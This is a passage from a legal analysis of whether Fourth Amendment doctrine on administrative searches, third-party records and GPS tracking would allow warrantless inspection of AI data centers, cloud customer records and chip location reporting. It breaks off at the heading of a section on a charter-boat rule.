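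The justices in Burger also divided over the inspection's immediate objective. Brennan argued that once Burger admitted to having no license and no police book, he had already violated every administrative rule that applied to him, so the officers had nothing left to look for except evidence of crime. The majority answered that a dismantler could then escape inspection by keeping no records. The motel owners in Patel similarly objected that the register checks were really criminal investigations, but the U.S. Supreme Court declined to decide the question because it struck down the ordinance on other grounds.

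Compute inspections could fall on either side of this line. A program that required operators to keep an accurate inventory, with civil fines for errors and a deadline to correct them, would have an immediate regulatory objective even if some inspections exposed smugglers. A program whose only real consequence was a referral to prosecutors would look more like the Charleston tests. Brennan also pointed to a harder question that Burger did not settle, which is whether a government could make existing crimes administrative violations too and then search for them without probable cause. Diverting chips to a prohibited buyer would be an obvious test case, since export law punishes it both criminally and administratively.

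### How lower courts have read the two decisions

Long before Patel, lower courts had extended the closely regulated category to industries such as trucking, food production and taxidermy. Landmark Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm that campaigns for limited government, compiled these examples in a brief urging the Supreme Court to hear a lobsterman's challenge to GPS tracking. The brief is advocacy, but it identifies a real inconsistency in how the Court treated licenses, which counted as evidence of close regulation in Burger but received almost no weight in Patel. It also quotes a student note in the Harvard Law Review that criticized the Patel Court for borrowing from Brennan's dissent in Burger without explaining how Burger could still stand.

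Courts disagree most clearly about whether an industry must be dangerous to count as closely regulated. According to the Tenth Circuit, the Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat danger as one factor among several, while the Eighth Circuit seems to require it. The choice of test could decide a case about compute, because a lightly regulated industry that poses a serious hazard might qualify under the flexible test. If danger is required, the government must prove it before the other factors matter.

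Some judges have moved away from the lenient approach of Burger in 1987, as in Johnson v. Smith. Scott Johnson trains other people's bird dogs at the Kansas homestead where he lives with his wife. State law allowed inspectors to arrive without notice or a warrant, and charged a $200 fee if nobody let them in within 30 minutes. The trial judge dismissed the couple's Fourth Amendment claim. The appeals court revived it, considering four factors: the history of warrantless inspections in the industry, how extensive and intrusive the regulations are, whether other jurisdictions regulate similarly, and whether the industry would threaten public welfare if unregulated.

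Kansas had detailed rules on housing, feeding and cleaning, which counted in its favor. But it had inspected training kennels for only 33 years, and only nine states allowed surprise warrantless inspections of them, compared with the 38 in Burger. The court refused to treat Johnson like breeders and pet shops. His customers own the dogs and will go elsewhere if he mistreats the animals, so the reasons for inspecting a puppy mill may not apply to him. The decision was preliminary. The judges had to assume that the couple's allegations were true, and Kansas could still win with better evidence.

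Other courts have defined closely regulated industries more broadly. In Calzone v. Olson (2019), the Eighth Circuit treated a rancher's dump truck as part of the commercial trucking industry even though he used it only for his own ranch. In Liberty Coins v. Goodman (2018), the Sixth Circuit treated precious-metal dealers as closely regulated, but held that Ohio could not inspect all their records without a warrant. Only one dealer in three years had refused an inspector's request, so the state had not shown that it needed this power.

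Hans (2018), in *Curing Administrative Search Decay*, makes a different criticism of the doctrine's growth, arguing that courts have relaxed the limits on suspicionless searches while the searches themselves have grown. The early cases allowed such searches only if the intrusion was small, officials needed little discretion, and no less sweeping method would work. An inspector in 1967 looked at wiring, whereas a city that regulates Uber or Airbnb can demand location histories and payment details for thousands of customers. Because of the third-party doctrine, the customers usually cannot object.

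Hans illustrates the danger with taxi records that New York City released in 2014. The city had tried to hide the identities of the drivers and cars, but a computer scientist recovered them, and a graduate student then used photographs of celebrities getting into cabs to work out their trips. Hans would require regulators to tailor each search narrowly to its purpose. The critique applies less to a count of the chips in a building, which reveals little about anyone, than to records of what each customer ran, which would be the kind of rich, secondhand data that concerns Hans.

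### Is AI compute closely regulated today?

The government's best argument would begin with export controls. Exporters already need a federal license to send advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China. Since November 2026, they have also needed one for chips that they know will go into a data center renting large amounts of compute to such companies. In Biswell, the Court said that gun inspections helped keep weapons in regular, traceable channels and away from undesirable buyers. Chip controls have nearly the same aims. A court might fairly conclude that a company dealing in controlled chips, like the pawnshop owner in Biswell, entered the business knowing that it would be subject to inspection.

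The government would then argue that advanced AI is hazardous and new. It could say that a risk to national security should count for at least as much as car theft, the mostly economic harm on which the junkyard exception rested. It could cite the nuclear-power remark in Dewey to explain the industry's lack of inspection history. The Tenth Circuit has read that remark broadly, saying that a new industry that poses a substantial threat could qualify as closely regulated without a regulatory history of its own.

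The case against treating AI compute as a closely regulated industry is stronger at present. Nobody needs a federal license to run a data center in the United States. Export rules apply to shipments, so they may have little effect on a Virginia operator that buys chips from an American supplier and rents them to American customers. The rules that cover its daily business, such as building codes, wage laws, taxes and environmental permits, also cover warehouses and hospitals, and Patel held that general rules of this kind do not make an industry closely regulated. There is also no tradition of inspecting computers, and compute appears to have no equivalent of the 38 state junkyard laws.

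The nuclear comparison also supports the government less than it seems to. In Dewey, the Court reasoned that a short history of regulation should not rule out a carefully structured program. It said that what ultimately matters is how pervasive and regular the regulation is, and it did not say that danger could replace regulation. Nuclear plants were new in 1981, as AI data centers are now, but they operated under federal licenses and detailed safety rules, and AI data centers are not subject to anything similar.

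Hazard is the most contestable point. A data center is much like a hotel because its owner rents space to strangers, most of whom do nothing wrong. The majority in Patel noted that practically any business "can be put to use for nefarious ends". A junkyard is not dangerous in itself either, but it differed from a hotel because so much of the trade in stolen parts passed through it. The government would therefore have to show that dangerous AI development is similarly concentrated in identifiable places. This is plausible for training the most powerful models, because so few firms have enough chips. It would be much harder to show for ordinary cloud servers, or for the recommender systems that the Commerce Department itself exempted from licensing.

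Much would depend on how a court defined the industry. If judges followed the Tenth Circuit and looked closely at differences within a trade, they would probably separate exporters of advanced chips, developers of frontier models, and companies that only operate data centers. Exporters have the weakest claim to privacy because they already work under a licensing system. But they could argue that their licenses cover particular shipments, whereas Burger and the pawnshop owner needed a license to be in business at all. A court today would probably hold that domestic data centers are not closely regulated, and might well say the same of exporters.

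### Could Congress make it so?

Congress could respond by passing an inspection law and arguing that the law itself makes data centers closely regulated. Brennan called this reasoning "obvious bootstrapping" in his Burger dissent, and the majority in Patel hinted at the same objection by saying that Los Angeles "wisely refrains" from relying on the ordinance it was defending to show that hotels were closely regulated. The exception depends on how much privacy owners can reasonably expect. If an inspection law could itself remove that expectation, the Fourth Amendment would place almost no limit on inspecting businesses.

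In Free Speech Coalition v. Attorney General (2016), the Third Circuit doubted that the government could make an industry closely regulated "by simply mandating" inspections, particularly an industry that had existed long before the rule. The Tenth Circuit agreed and left the Kansas inspection clause out of its analysis, except to note that the clause was fairly recent.

The older cases are less strict about this. In Burger, the Court listed the duty to let police see records and inventory among the provisions that made dismantlers closely regulated. The Gun Control Act, which governed the pawnshop in Biswell, was only four years old when the Court decided that case. In Dewey, the Court was not troubled that the mine inspections came from the same 1977 statute as many of the rules they enforced.

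These decisions can be reconciled by considering the inspection clause separately from the rest of the regulatory scheme. Suppose Congress required a license to operate a very large AI cluster, set security standards, and made operators keep an inventory of chips and report serious incidents. Those duties would regulate the business even if no inspector ever came, so counting them toward close regulation would not be circular, even if Congress added inspections in the same bill. The duties would also have to be specific to AI compute, or they would not count under Patel. A statute that only required data centers to admit inspectors would include no such duties to support a finding of close regulation.

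Some circularity remains even then, because companies that already run data centers never chose to enter a licensed trade. The Third Circuit's remark about long-established industries would help them. The government would reply that running huge clusters to train AI is a recent kind of business, and a court would have to decide whether it is new or a larger version of a business that is decades old.

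Congress also may not be able to avoid the question by treating every license as consent to inspection, as Kansas did with its kennels. The couple in Kansas argued that the state could not make them give up their Fourth Amendment rights to get a license, and the appeals court revived that claim along with the main one. If the inspections are unreasonable, requiring license applicants to consent to them probably would not make them constitutional.

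### Meeting the Burger test

Even if a court found large AI clusters closely regulated, the government would still have to meet the three conditions from Burger. A substantial interest would be the easiest to show, but a worthy general goal is not enough. Kansas wanted to protect animals, and the judges asked for reasons to think that regulating training kennels in particular would do so. A compute law would need similar findings about the facilities it covered.

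Inspection rules could replace a warrant if Congress copied the better statutes. Kansas inspects kennels every 15 to 24 months if they passed their last three inspections and every 3 to 12 months if they recently failed one, always on weekdays between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. The Tenth Circuit assumed that this was adequate. A compute law could set a similar schedule based on cluster size and let inspectors examine items such as serial numbers and inventory records, but not model weights or customer data.

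Necessity would be the hardest condition to meet. As in Barlow's, an inspector with a warrant could still arrive unannounced, and there are few enough large data centers for a regulator to get a warrant for each inspection. The Tenth Circuit said that the government needs evidence from practice that it cannot enforce its rules without warrantless searches. No such evidence exists yet for AI compute. A regulator could begin to collect it by inspecting under warrants for a few years and recording how often operators refused entry or concealed what they had.

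## Customer records held by companies: Carpenter and Chatrie

A regulator may not need to enter a data center if the cloud company can answer the regulator's questions from records it already keeps. The company might be willing to answer, but a customer who objects has to show that the government searched something of the customer's own. For about forty years, the third-party doctrine made this very hard to show. The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in Carpenter v. United States in 2018, and again in Chatrie v. United States on June 29, 2026.

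### Bank slips and dialed numbers

In United States v. Miller (1976), the government used subpoenas to get a man's checks, deposit slips and financial statements from his banks. The Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, because he had voluntarily given the information to the banks, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business. In doing so, he had taken the risk that the banks would pass it on to the government. In Smith v. Maryland (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a telephone subscriber dialed, since he had given them to the phone company.

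Neither case involved the contents of a private communication. In *The Heidi Group, Incorporated v. Texas Health and Human Services Commission* (2025), a Fifth Circuit case about files stored on Dropbox, Judge Andrew Oldham traced the distinction between a communication's contents and its outward features to *Ex parte Jackson* (1878). The Supreme Court held in *Jackson* that the Fourth Amendment protected the contents of a sealed letter in the mail as if the sender had kept them at home, but did not cover the letter's outward form and weight.

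Later courts carried the distinction over to the internet. The Sixth Circuit protected the contents of emails in 2010. The Ninth Circuit had held in 2008 that people have no such protection for the addresses on their emails, the IP addresses of the websites they visit, or the total amount of data their accounts send and receive. A cloud company's tally of the chip-hours a customer has used looks much like that total.

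### Carpenter's two questions

In Carpenter, police investigating a string of Radio Shack robberies got location records for a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, from his wireless carriers without a warrant. A carrier logs the time and cell site whenever a phone connects to its network, and keeps these logs for purposes such as finding weak spots in its coverage. The logs located Carpenter about 101 times a day, each time to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles.

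Under Miller and Smith, the government should have won, because Carpenter's phone had transmitted his location to the carriers. The Court instead asked how revealing the records were and whether he had truly shared them. It found them far more revealing than bank slips, since people carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters, and the police could use the records to trace anyone's past movements. It also thought that he had not shared them in any ordinary sense, because people can hardly do without a cell phone and almost any use of one creates a record of its location.

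The Court left Miller and Smith in place and held only that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It did not decide whether the police could obtain records for a shorter period without a warrant.

### The robbery in Midlothian

On the afternoon of May 20, 2019, a man with a gun robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left on foot with $195,000. Witnesses and cameras showed that he had come from the corner of a church next door, apparently talking on a cell phone, but the police could not identify him. On June 14 they asked a Virginia magistrate for a geofence warrant. Under such a warrant, the police draw a boundary on a map, and a company reports whose phones were inside it at a given time.

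The warrant went to Google, which kept a record called Location History for users who had turned the feature on. It logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. Google had received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, and it had worked out a three-step procedure for them with law enforcement officials:

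1. Google gave the police location data, without names, for every phone within 150 meters of the credit union between 4:20 and 5:20 p.m. There were 19 users.
2. The police narrowed the list to nine. For those nine, Google provided their movements inside and outside the circle from 3:50 to 5:50 p.m., still without names.
3. The police picked three of the nine, and Google identified them.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it. He asked the trial judge to suppress the data. The judge found that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. On appeal, a panel of the Fourth Circuit held that there had been no search, since Chatrie had voluntarily exposed two hours of data to Google. The full Fourth Circuit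 split seven to seven on that question and affirmed the trial judge's decision in a single sentence.

The Supreme Court agreed to decide only whether the police had violated the Fourth Amendment, not whether the evidence should be suppressed. Six justices held that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of them, and Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result for different reasons.

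### Why two hours of data was still a search

The government mainly argued that two hours of a person's movements reveal little about their life. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, partly because a single trip to a psychiatrist or a criminal defense lawyer can be very private, and because two hours is enough to find out who attended a political rally.

The Court's broader answer was that the Fourth Amendment applies even to small intrusions. An officer who opens a front door just enough to see the rug has searched the house. In Katz v. United States (1967), the wiretap case behind the modern privacy test, the police had recorded only 18 minutes of conversation. The Court was also not reassured by short requests, because officials could use hindsight to choose any two hours from a complete record. And it doubted that judges could apply a grace period sensibly. If six hours were exempt, it asked,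 could an officer request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.?

This reasoning matters for any monitoring rule that would reach protected data. The government could not justify demanding a customer's private files by asking for only a few. A rule that made cloud companies keep very detailed logs in case officials wanted them later would also come closer to the kind of complete, searchable record that worried the majority, even if each request were small.

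The government also argued that Chatrie had truly shared his location, because Location History was optional and only about a third of Google's account holders had turned it on. The majority replied that Google repeatedly pressed users to enable it. Google warned Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" without it, and the prompt did not say how often or how precisely Google would track them. The majority added that a test based on the share of users who sign up would be hard to apply. The government had conceded at argument that the case would be much closer if 80 percent of active account holders used the feature.

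Most importantly, the majority observed that nearly everything people do on a smartphone, such as sending an email or uploading a photo, requires a choice of this kind. If choosing to use a service counted as sharing, almost nothing people keep in the cloud would be private.

### Whose records are they?

The most useful part of the opinion for cloud customers compares Google's records with those in Carpenter. Carriers keep cell-site records for their own business purposes, and most phone users do not know the records exist. Location History, by contrast, worked like a journal that users could edit and consult to see where they had eaten or how far they had walked. The U.S. Supreme Court likened it to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even though they sit on Google's servers.

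The comparison suggests that the code, data and models a cloud company holds for a developer resemble the emails and documents, because the developer put them there. The company's log of how many chips the developer reserved, and for how long, resembles a carrier's log or a bank's ledger, because the company wrote it for itself.

The division is not a complete test, though, because Carpenter protected logs that the carriers themselves made. It did so because the logs revealed so much and the customer had no real choice about creating them. A cloud customer could also win protection for the company's records, but it would have to show that they were comparably revealing, and the company's having made them would count against the customer.

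Support for protecting stored files extends beyond the majority. The law professor Orin Kerr supported the government in his *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), but he accepted that people have Fourth Amendment rights in their online "virtual private lockers". He argued that Chatrie probably lacked enough control over his location records for them to count as a locker, and the majority saw those records differently. A customer's encrypted storage on a rented server fits the locker idea much more easily than a log of a phone's movements does.

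### Gorsuch, Alito and Barrett

Gorsuch would drop the test based on expectations of privacy, which he thinks has no basis in the Constitution's text. He would ask whether the government searched a person's "papers" or "effects". On the evidence before the Court, he thought that effects meant almost any personal property, and he concluded that Location History belonged to Chatrie. Google's terms called it the user's information, and users could edit, export or delete it. Google had also promised to guard it against unauthorized access. Google's right to use the data for some purposes did not change who owned it, just as handing car keys to a valet does not give away the car. Gorsuch added that the government searched the data when it made Google look through it, and again when officers examined the results.

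Gorsuch's approach would suit business customers in one respect, because it depends on who owns the information rather than how intimate it is. One of the historical sources he cited defines "effects" to include "commercial items and goods". A company whose cloud contract says that it owns and controls its files could make the same argument that Gorsuch made for Chatrie. It would have more trouble making that argument about the cloud company's billing and usage records, which customers normally cannot edit or delete.

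Justice Samuel Alito's dissent would have given customers much less protection. He argued that, at least until the late nineteenth century, an order to produce documents was not a search. In his view, if Chatrie had hired a travel agency that kept a detailed chronicle of his trips, a grand jury could have subpoenaed it, and he would have had no ground to object. Alito also distinguished between files and the facts in them. Google had used Chatrie's files to make a spreadsheet of where he had been, rather than giving the police the files themselves, and Alito argued that nobody owns facts of that kind.

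That argument would help a regulator who asked a cloud company only to report whether a customer's training run had crossed a threshold, because the company would be stating a fact about the customer rather than handing over the customer's code. But no other justice joined this part of the dissent. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part saying the Court should not have decided the case. The majority replied that Carpenter had already rejected the idea that compelled production is never a search.

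Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that she had "no quarrel with Carpenter" but dissented because Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements to Google. She joined the parts of Alito's dissent that applied Miller and read Carpenter narrowly. Alito described Google as a business that, much like the bank in Miller, used its customers' data for its own purposes. A cloud company cannot use encrypted files that way if it cannot read them, so Barrett's position leaves some room to protect them.

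### What has happened since the ruling

The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the Fourth Circuit. The majority remarked that the warrant included very little about how officers should narrow the list. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held the later steps unconstitutional. She pointed out that the police first asked for additional data and account information on all 19 users and narrowed their request only because Google insisted.

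Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) reported in October that the Fourth Circuit had taken further briefs and scheduled an argument. Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reported that a former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors had urged the court to find the warrant too broad. On December 2, Reason's *The Fourth Circuit Returns to Chatrie* (2026) described the renewed case as focused on the warrant. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

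Chatrie himself will probably gain nothing from the ruling. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), an analysis from the University of North Carolina, predicts that the courts will admit the evidence because the police relied on the warrant in good faith. The good-faith exception would matter less to a cloud customer seeking an injunction against a monitoring rule, since it concerns the suppression of evidence.

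Lower courts have had only five months to apply the ruling. Requests for search engines to name everyone who searched for certain words are the dispute most likely to show how far it extends. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that state courts had already split on these requests. Colorado's highest court required a warrant in 2023, and Pennsylvania's held in 2025 that none was necessary. The firm groups them with geofence warrants as "reverse" requests, in which a company searches its records for every user who matches a description.

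A rule requiring cloud companies to report every customer above a certain amount of compute would have the same structure, so it would become more vulnerable if courts came to distrust all reverse requests. For now the ruling covers only location records, and a list of large compute customers is less sensitive than a list of people who were near a bank, a church or a clinic. A fixed threshold in a published rule would also leave officials much less discretion than the police had when they chose nine users and then three.

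### Records that do not show location

The majority described its holding in terms of cell-phone location information, and commentators disagree about what follows for other data. According to NC Criminal Law, the ruling casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for all digital information. The law firm WilmerHale's client alert *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* concludes that Miller and Smith are still good law but are shrinking in scope. Gorsuch asked whether the majority meant to give the doctrine "a quiet burial".

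WilmerHale's reading fits the opinion better. The majority did not overrule Miller or Smith, and it relied on Carpenter's contrast between location records and the "limited types of personal information" in those cases. Alito objected that this line makes little sense, because card payments can reveal a person's religion, politics and health as fully as a phone can, and life without a bank card is hardly easier than life without a phone. His criticism of the doctrine has force. For predicting what courts will do, though, it matters that Miller still covers bank records even though they are revealing and hard to avoid.

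Courts would probably treat a cloud company's usage records like bank records. A rival might learn something about a developer's plans from its chip-hours, but nothing about anyone's family or faith. The sharing is also more deliberate than it was in Chatrie, because a developer that rents thousands of chips signs a contract for a stated quantity and knows that the company meters its use for billing. The developer could argue that, like phone users who depend on their carriers, a firm without its own data center has no real alternative to the cloud. But firms depend on banks in the same way.

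The argument would be stronger for more detailed records. A minute-by-minute log of how each chip performed could reveal what kind of model a developer was building and which experiments had failed. A court might find such a log closer to the detailed chronicle in Carpenter than to the list of phone numbers in Smith, though no court has yet gone that far for a business. The identity and payment details that companies collect from customers are the closest match to the records in Miller.

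A company can also put records out of the government's reach by not holding them. Since July 2025 Google has stored Location History on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Confidential computing could similarly leave cloud companies unable to disclose what their customers run.

### Customers that are businesses

Chatrie concerned a person, and the majority wrote throughout about individuals and their private lives. Its examples of what location data reveals, such as visits to a doctor or a place of worship, have no close counterpart for a corporation. Morton Salt, which gives corporations a weaker privacy right than individuals, also remains good law. A court could rely on these points to limit Chatrie to personal data.

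The Fifth Circuit's Heidi Group decision, issued a year before Chatrie, supports the opposite conclusion for stored files. Heidi, a network of clinics that had contracts to provide health care for Texas, dismissed an employee but forgot to cut off her access to its Dropbox folder. According to Heidi's complaint, which the judges had to take as true at that stage, a state investigator encouraged her to send him what she found. She entered the folder 34 times over about eleven months.

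The investigator argued that Heidi had given up its privacy by storing the files with Dropbox. Oldham rejected this argument because the files, unlike Miller's checks, were Heidi's own business records, and Dropbox's employees did not see them in the ordinary course of business. He compared the files to letters and phone calls, but added that the government might not have conducted a search if it had only asked Dropbox whether Heidi had an account or when Heidi had used it.

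For compute, that reservation matters as much as the holding. It suggests that an AI company has Fourth Amendment protection for the files it keeps on rented machines, but may have none for the fact that it is a customer or the times when it used the machines. The decision binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but the majority in Chatrie later reasoned about stored documents in much the same way.

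Texas also cited contract terms promising it "unrestricted access" to Heidi's records. The court held that these terms required Heidi to provide records on request but did not allow officials to secretly access the folder. An AI company that accepted similar terms in a government contract or license could make the same argument against covert monitoring, but not against an open request for records.

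### Demands from regulators

All the leading cases about customer records arose from criminal investigations. In Chatrie, the Court tied the warrant requirement to searches that officials undertake "to discover evidence of a crime". It did not mention Patel or Morton Salt, so it left open what a regulator must do to get records that the Fourth Amendment protects.

In the Heidi Group case, Oldham treated searches of corporate books and records as generally administrative, because officials usually want to check compliance with reporting rules or contracts. For these searches he required a subpoena and a chance for precompliance review, as in Patel, but no warrant. The Texas investigator had neither obtained a subpoena nor allowed for review, although a subpoena would have been easy to get. Under this approach, Chatrie would make it easier for a cloud customer to show that a search had occurred,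 but the government could still justify the search without a warrant. If officials wanted the same files to prosecute the customer for smuggling chips, they would need a warrant based on probable cause.

WilmerHale notes that, apart from the Constitution, a federal statute already requires a warrant for stored content. Congress would therefore probably have to create an exception before a regulator could subpoena customers' files from cloud companies.

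It is also unclear who would get the review. In Patel, the hotel owner could contest a demand for the register, and the Court did not consider whether the guests could too. That makes sense if the records belong to the hotel. If a demand to a cloud company reaches files that belong to the customer, a hearing for the company alone may not be enough, since the company may have little reason to object and may not know which files are sensitive. Oldham wrote that "the subject of the search" must have an opportunity for review. If the customer is that subject, it would need notice of the demand before the company complied, and a rule requiring companies to report in secret would be hard to defend.

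## Tracking devices on work equipment: the lobster-boat and charter-boat cases

Chatrie concerned location records that a company already held. The government can also order a business to install devices that report its equipment's location. Federal appeals courts have upheld such rules for trucks and lobster boats and struck down one for charter boats. These decisions are the nearest precedents for a rule requiring AI chips to report their location. The constitutional background comes from three Supreme Court cases in which police hid trackers in suspects' property.

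### Hidden trackers: Knotts, Karo and Jones

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), Minnesota officers hid a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a five-gallon drum of chloroform with the seller's consent before the buyer took the drum away. They followed the car carrying it, partly by sight and partly by the beeper's signal, and traced the drum to a cabin in Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this tracking did not violate the Fourth Amendment, because anyone could have watched the car travel on public roads and arrive at the cabin. The Court did not rule on the beeper's installation because the defendant had not challenged it.

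It did so a year later, in *United States v. Karo* (1984). Drug agents had learned that three men ordered 50 gallons of ether from an informant in Albuquerque to extract cocaine from imported clothing. With the informant's consent, the agents replaced one of the ten cans with their own, which contained a beeper, and had all ten painted to match. The appeals court thought people could reasonably expect the things they buy not to contain tracking devices.

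The Supreme Court disagreed. When the agents installed the beeper, they owned the can and the informant owned the ether, so the installation violated nobody's rights. The government learned nothing from the transfer of the can to the buyer, because nobody was monitoring the beeper yet. The transfer made a later invasion of privacy possible, but the Court said that only an actual invasion counts as a search. The transfer was not a seizure either, since an unwanted object in the can did not meaningfully interfere with the buyer's possession of the can.

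The Court held, however, that monitoring the beeper inside a house was a search. The ether passed through several houses and two storage facilities before it reached a rented house in Taos, New Mexico, where agents used the beeper's signal to confirm that the ether was still inside. The Court reasoned that an agent would have needed a warrant to enter the house secretly and check. Tracing the ether to the second storage facility was not an illegal search, because the beeper could not show which locker held the cans, and the agents found the locker by its smell.

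In *US v. Jones* (2012), investigators had a warrant to attach a GPS device to a Jeep that Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner, was already using, but they attached it a day late and in Maryland, outside the area the warrant covered. Over 28 days the device sent more than 2,000 pages of data, accurate to within 50 to 100 feet. The government argued that Jones could not expect privacy on public roads. Five justices held that this did not matter, because the government had physically occupied private property to get information. They said the privacy test supplemented the older property test without replacing it.

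The majority explained that Karo had lost because he "accepted the container as it came to him, beeper and all", and so could not object to the beeper's presence. Jones already had the Jeep when the agents attached their device. Officials who attach a tracker without the owner's consent to equipment a business already owns therefore commit a trespass, but a tracker that a manufacturer or seller installs before the sale is not a trespass against the buyer.

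This distinction settles only the property question. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, said that tracking by electronic signal alone would still have to meet the privacy test. Justice Sonia Sotomayor foresaw that the government would increasingly be able to use factory- or owner-installed trackers without touching anyone's vehicle. She, Justice Samuel Alito and the three justices who joined his opinion thought that long-term GPS monitoring would invade reasonable expectations of privacy in most criminal investigations. So a buyer who cannot object to a tracker's presence in a product may still object to how the government uses it. The sellers in the two beeper cases had cooperated voluntarily. A manufacturer legally required to install trackers might have an objection of its own, though its customers would be in much the same position as Karo.

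### Electronic logs in trucks

Federal law has regulated the working hours of interstate truck drivers since 1935, and drivers had to record their hours on paper. Judge David Hamilton noted in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Ass'n v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016) that paper logs are easy to get wrong or falsify. In 2012 Congress ordered the Transportation Department to require electronic logs instead. According to Justia's summary of the case, the devices connect to the engine and automatically record whether it is running, the time, and the truck's approximate location. Congress told the department to consider drivers' privacy and to guard against companies using the devices to harass drivers.

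An association of independent drivers had already defeated one version of the rule. The association sued again over the final version, partly on Fourth Amendment grounds, and lost in the Seventh Circuit in October 2016. The law firm Holland & Knight (2017) reported that the judges placed the devices within the exception for pervasively (or closely) regulated industries. The Supreme Court declined to hear the drivers' appeal in June 2017, which ended the case.

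This is the easiest of the three rules to defend. Congress had expressly asked for the devices, and federal officials had regulated drivers' hours for eighty years. Drivers already had to disclose much of what the devices recorded, and the devices replaced an unreliable record with a better one.

### A position every minute: Thompson v. Wilson

Maine's rule for lobster boats is more intrusive. The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission, which fifteen states and the District of Columbia use to manage coastal fishing together, decided in March 2022 that lobster boats with federal permits must carry GPS trackers. Federal law requires member states to carry out the commission's plans. The commission wanted to keep North Atlantic right whales from getting tangled in fishing lines, collect better data on lobster stocks, and improve offshore enforcement. Maine adopted the rule in September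 2023 and began sending out the devices that November. Lobstermen who do not comply risk a fine of at least $100 and suspension of their licenses.

The tracker must stay on whenever the boat is in the water, including at the dock and on private trips. It records a position every minute, but the state's lawyers, Frey, Wright and Dafoe, told the Supreme Court in their *Brief in Opposition* that the rate falls to once every six hours when a boat is moored or docked. They said the commission chose the one-minute rate because it needed that rate to tell fishing from traveling and to estimate how many traps a boat was hauling.

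Frank Thompson has fished for lobster off the island of Vinalhaven for more than 55 years. He also uses his boat for family outings and to take islanders to the mainland in emergencies. He regards the placement of his traps as equivalent to a trade secret because it relies on knowledge his family has built up over five generations. He and four other lobstermen sued, and the trial judge dismissed the case but encouraged them to appeal. According to the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* by Thompson's lawyers, Garrison, Gilliam and colleagues, the judge wrote that the degree of intrusion would be "inimical" to the Fourth Amendment if the exception for closely regulated industries did not apply.

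Thompson alone appealed, and the First Circuit ruled against him in *Thompson v. Wilson* on November 18, 2025. Concessions by both sides had already decided much of the case. Maine had conceded that the tracking was a search, partly because the devices physically intruded on the boats. The lobstermen had conceded that their trade was closely regulated, which brought them under the lenient *Burger* test. The parties also agreed that the search was administrative and that Maine had a substantial interest in its lobster fishery. Thompson tried to withdraw the concession about close regulation on appeal, but the court would not let him.

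Thompson first argued that constant tracking was unreasonable whether or not it passed the Burger test. The court disagreed. It found no case that applied a separate reasonableness test on top of Burger, and it said the balancing he wanted came "pre-baked" into the test. The remaining question was whether the tracking met the test's three parts.

The parties agreed about Maine's interest in the fishery, which satisfied the first part of the test. Thompson focused mainly on the second part, necessity. He argued that the Patel decision on hotel registers had made this part stricter, so that Maine had to show it could not reach its goals by a less intrusive method. He said Maine could have sampled positions less often, or tracked boats only while they were fishing for lobster in federal waters.

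Judge Thompson, writing for the court, replied that the government has to show that it needs to search without a warrant, but the method it chooses need only reasonably serve its interest. In Patel, for example, the Supreme Court did not ask whether the police could have requested the registers by email. The lobsterman's alternatives would still have been warrantless searches, though milder ones. The court added that relying on lobstermen to switch trackers on and off, or to report their own positions, could distort the data.

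A regulator could rely on this reading to defend frequent reporting, because a court that followed it would not ask whether daily reports would have worked as well as reports every minute. But the ruling barely addresses the harder part of the necessity question, whether the government could have used warrants, since Thompson did not argue that Maine could have. If a business did make that argument, the government would have to explain why it could not use warrants.

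The third part of the test is whether the rules adequately replace a warrant. Thompson accepted that he had notice but compared the rule to a general warrant, the kind of open-ended search order that the Fourth Amendment was written to forbid. The court thought that automation weighed both for and against the rule, because a "mindless" device cannot single anyone out but searches constantly, unlike an inspector who visits now and then.

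The court accepted the constant search because lobstermen may haul their traps at almost any hour, subject to seasonal and weekend limits. It compared them to truckers, who drive around the clock and could evade business-hours inspections by traveling at night. The search was also limited in scope, since the device collected only time and position. The court gave little weight to Carpenter, the phone-location case, because that case concerned a search for evidence of crime.

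Shapiro and Burrus (2026), in their *Brief of the Manhattan Institute as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner*, made the best case against this part of the ruling. Every search that the Supreme Court has upheld under the exception was a separate event, such as a visit to a mine or a gun dealer's storeroom. They argued that the trucking comparison therefore fails, because an officer who may stop a truck at any hour still has to stop it, look, and let it go. They conceded that automation reduces officials' discretion, since nobody decides when to search if the search never stops, but they thought such a rule had no limit in time. They also warned that the same reasoning could apply in any closely regulated trade where a device could be used for monitoring.

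The criticism is strongest for private use of the boats. Entering a regulated trade may mean accepting less privacy in that trade, but that does not explain why Maine may track a boat when a family takes it on a day trip. The court said only that the rule applies to licensed boats while they are in the water. This objection would matter less for equipment that has no private use.

### The charter-boat rule that failed

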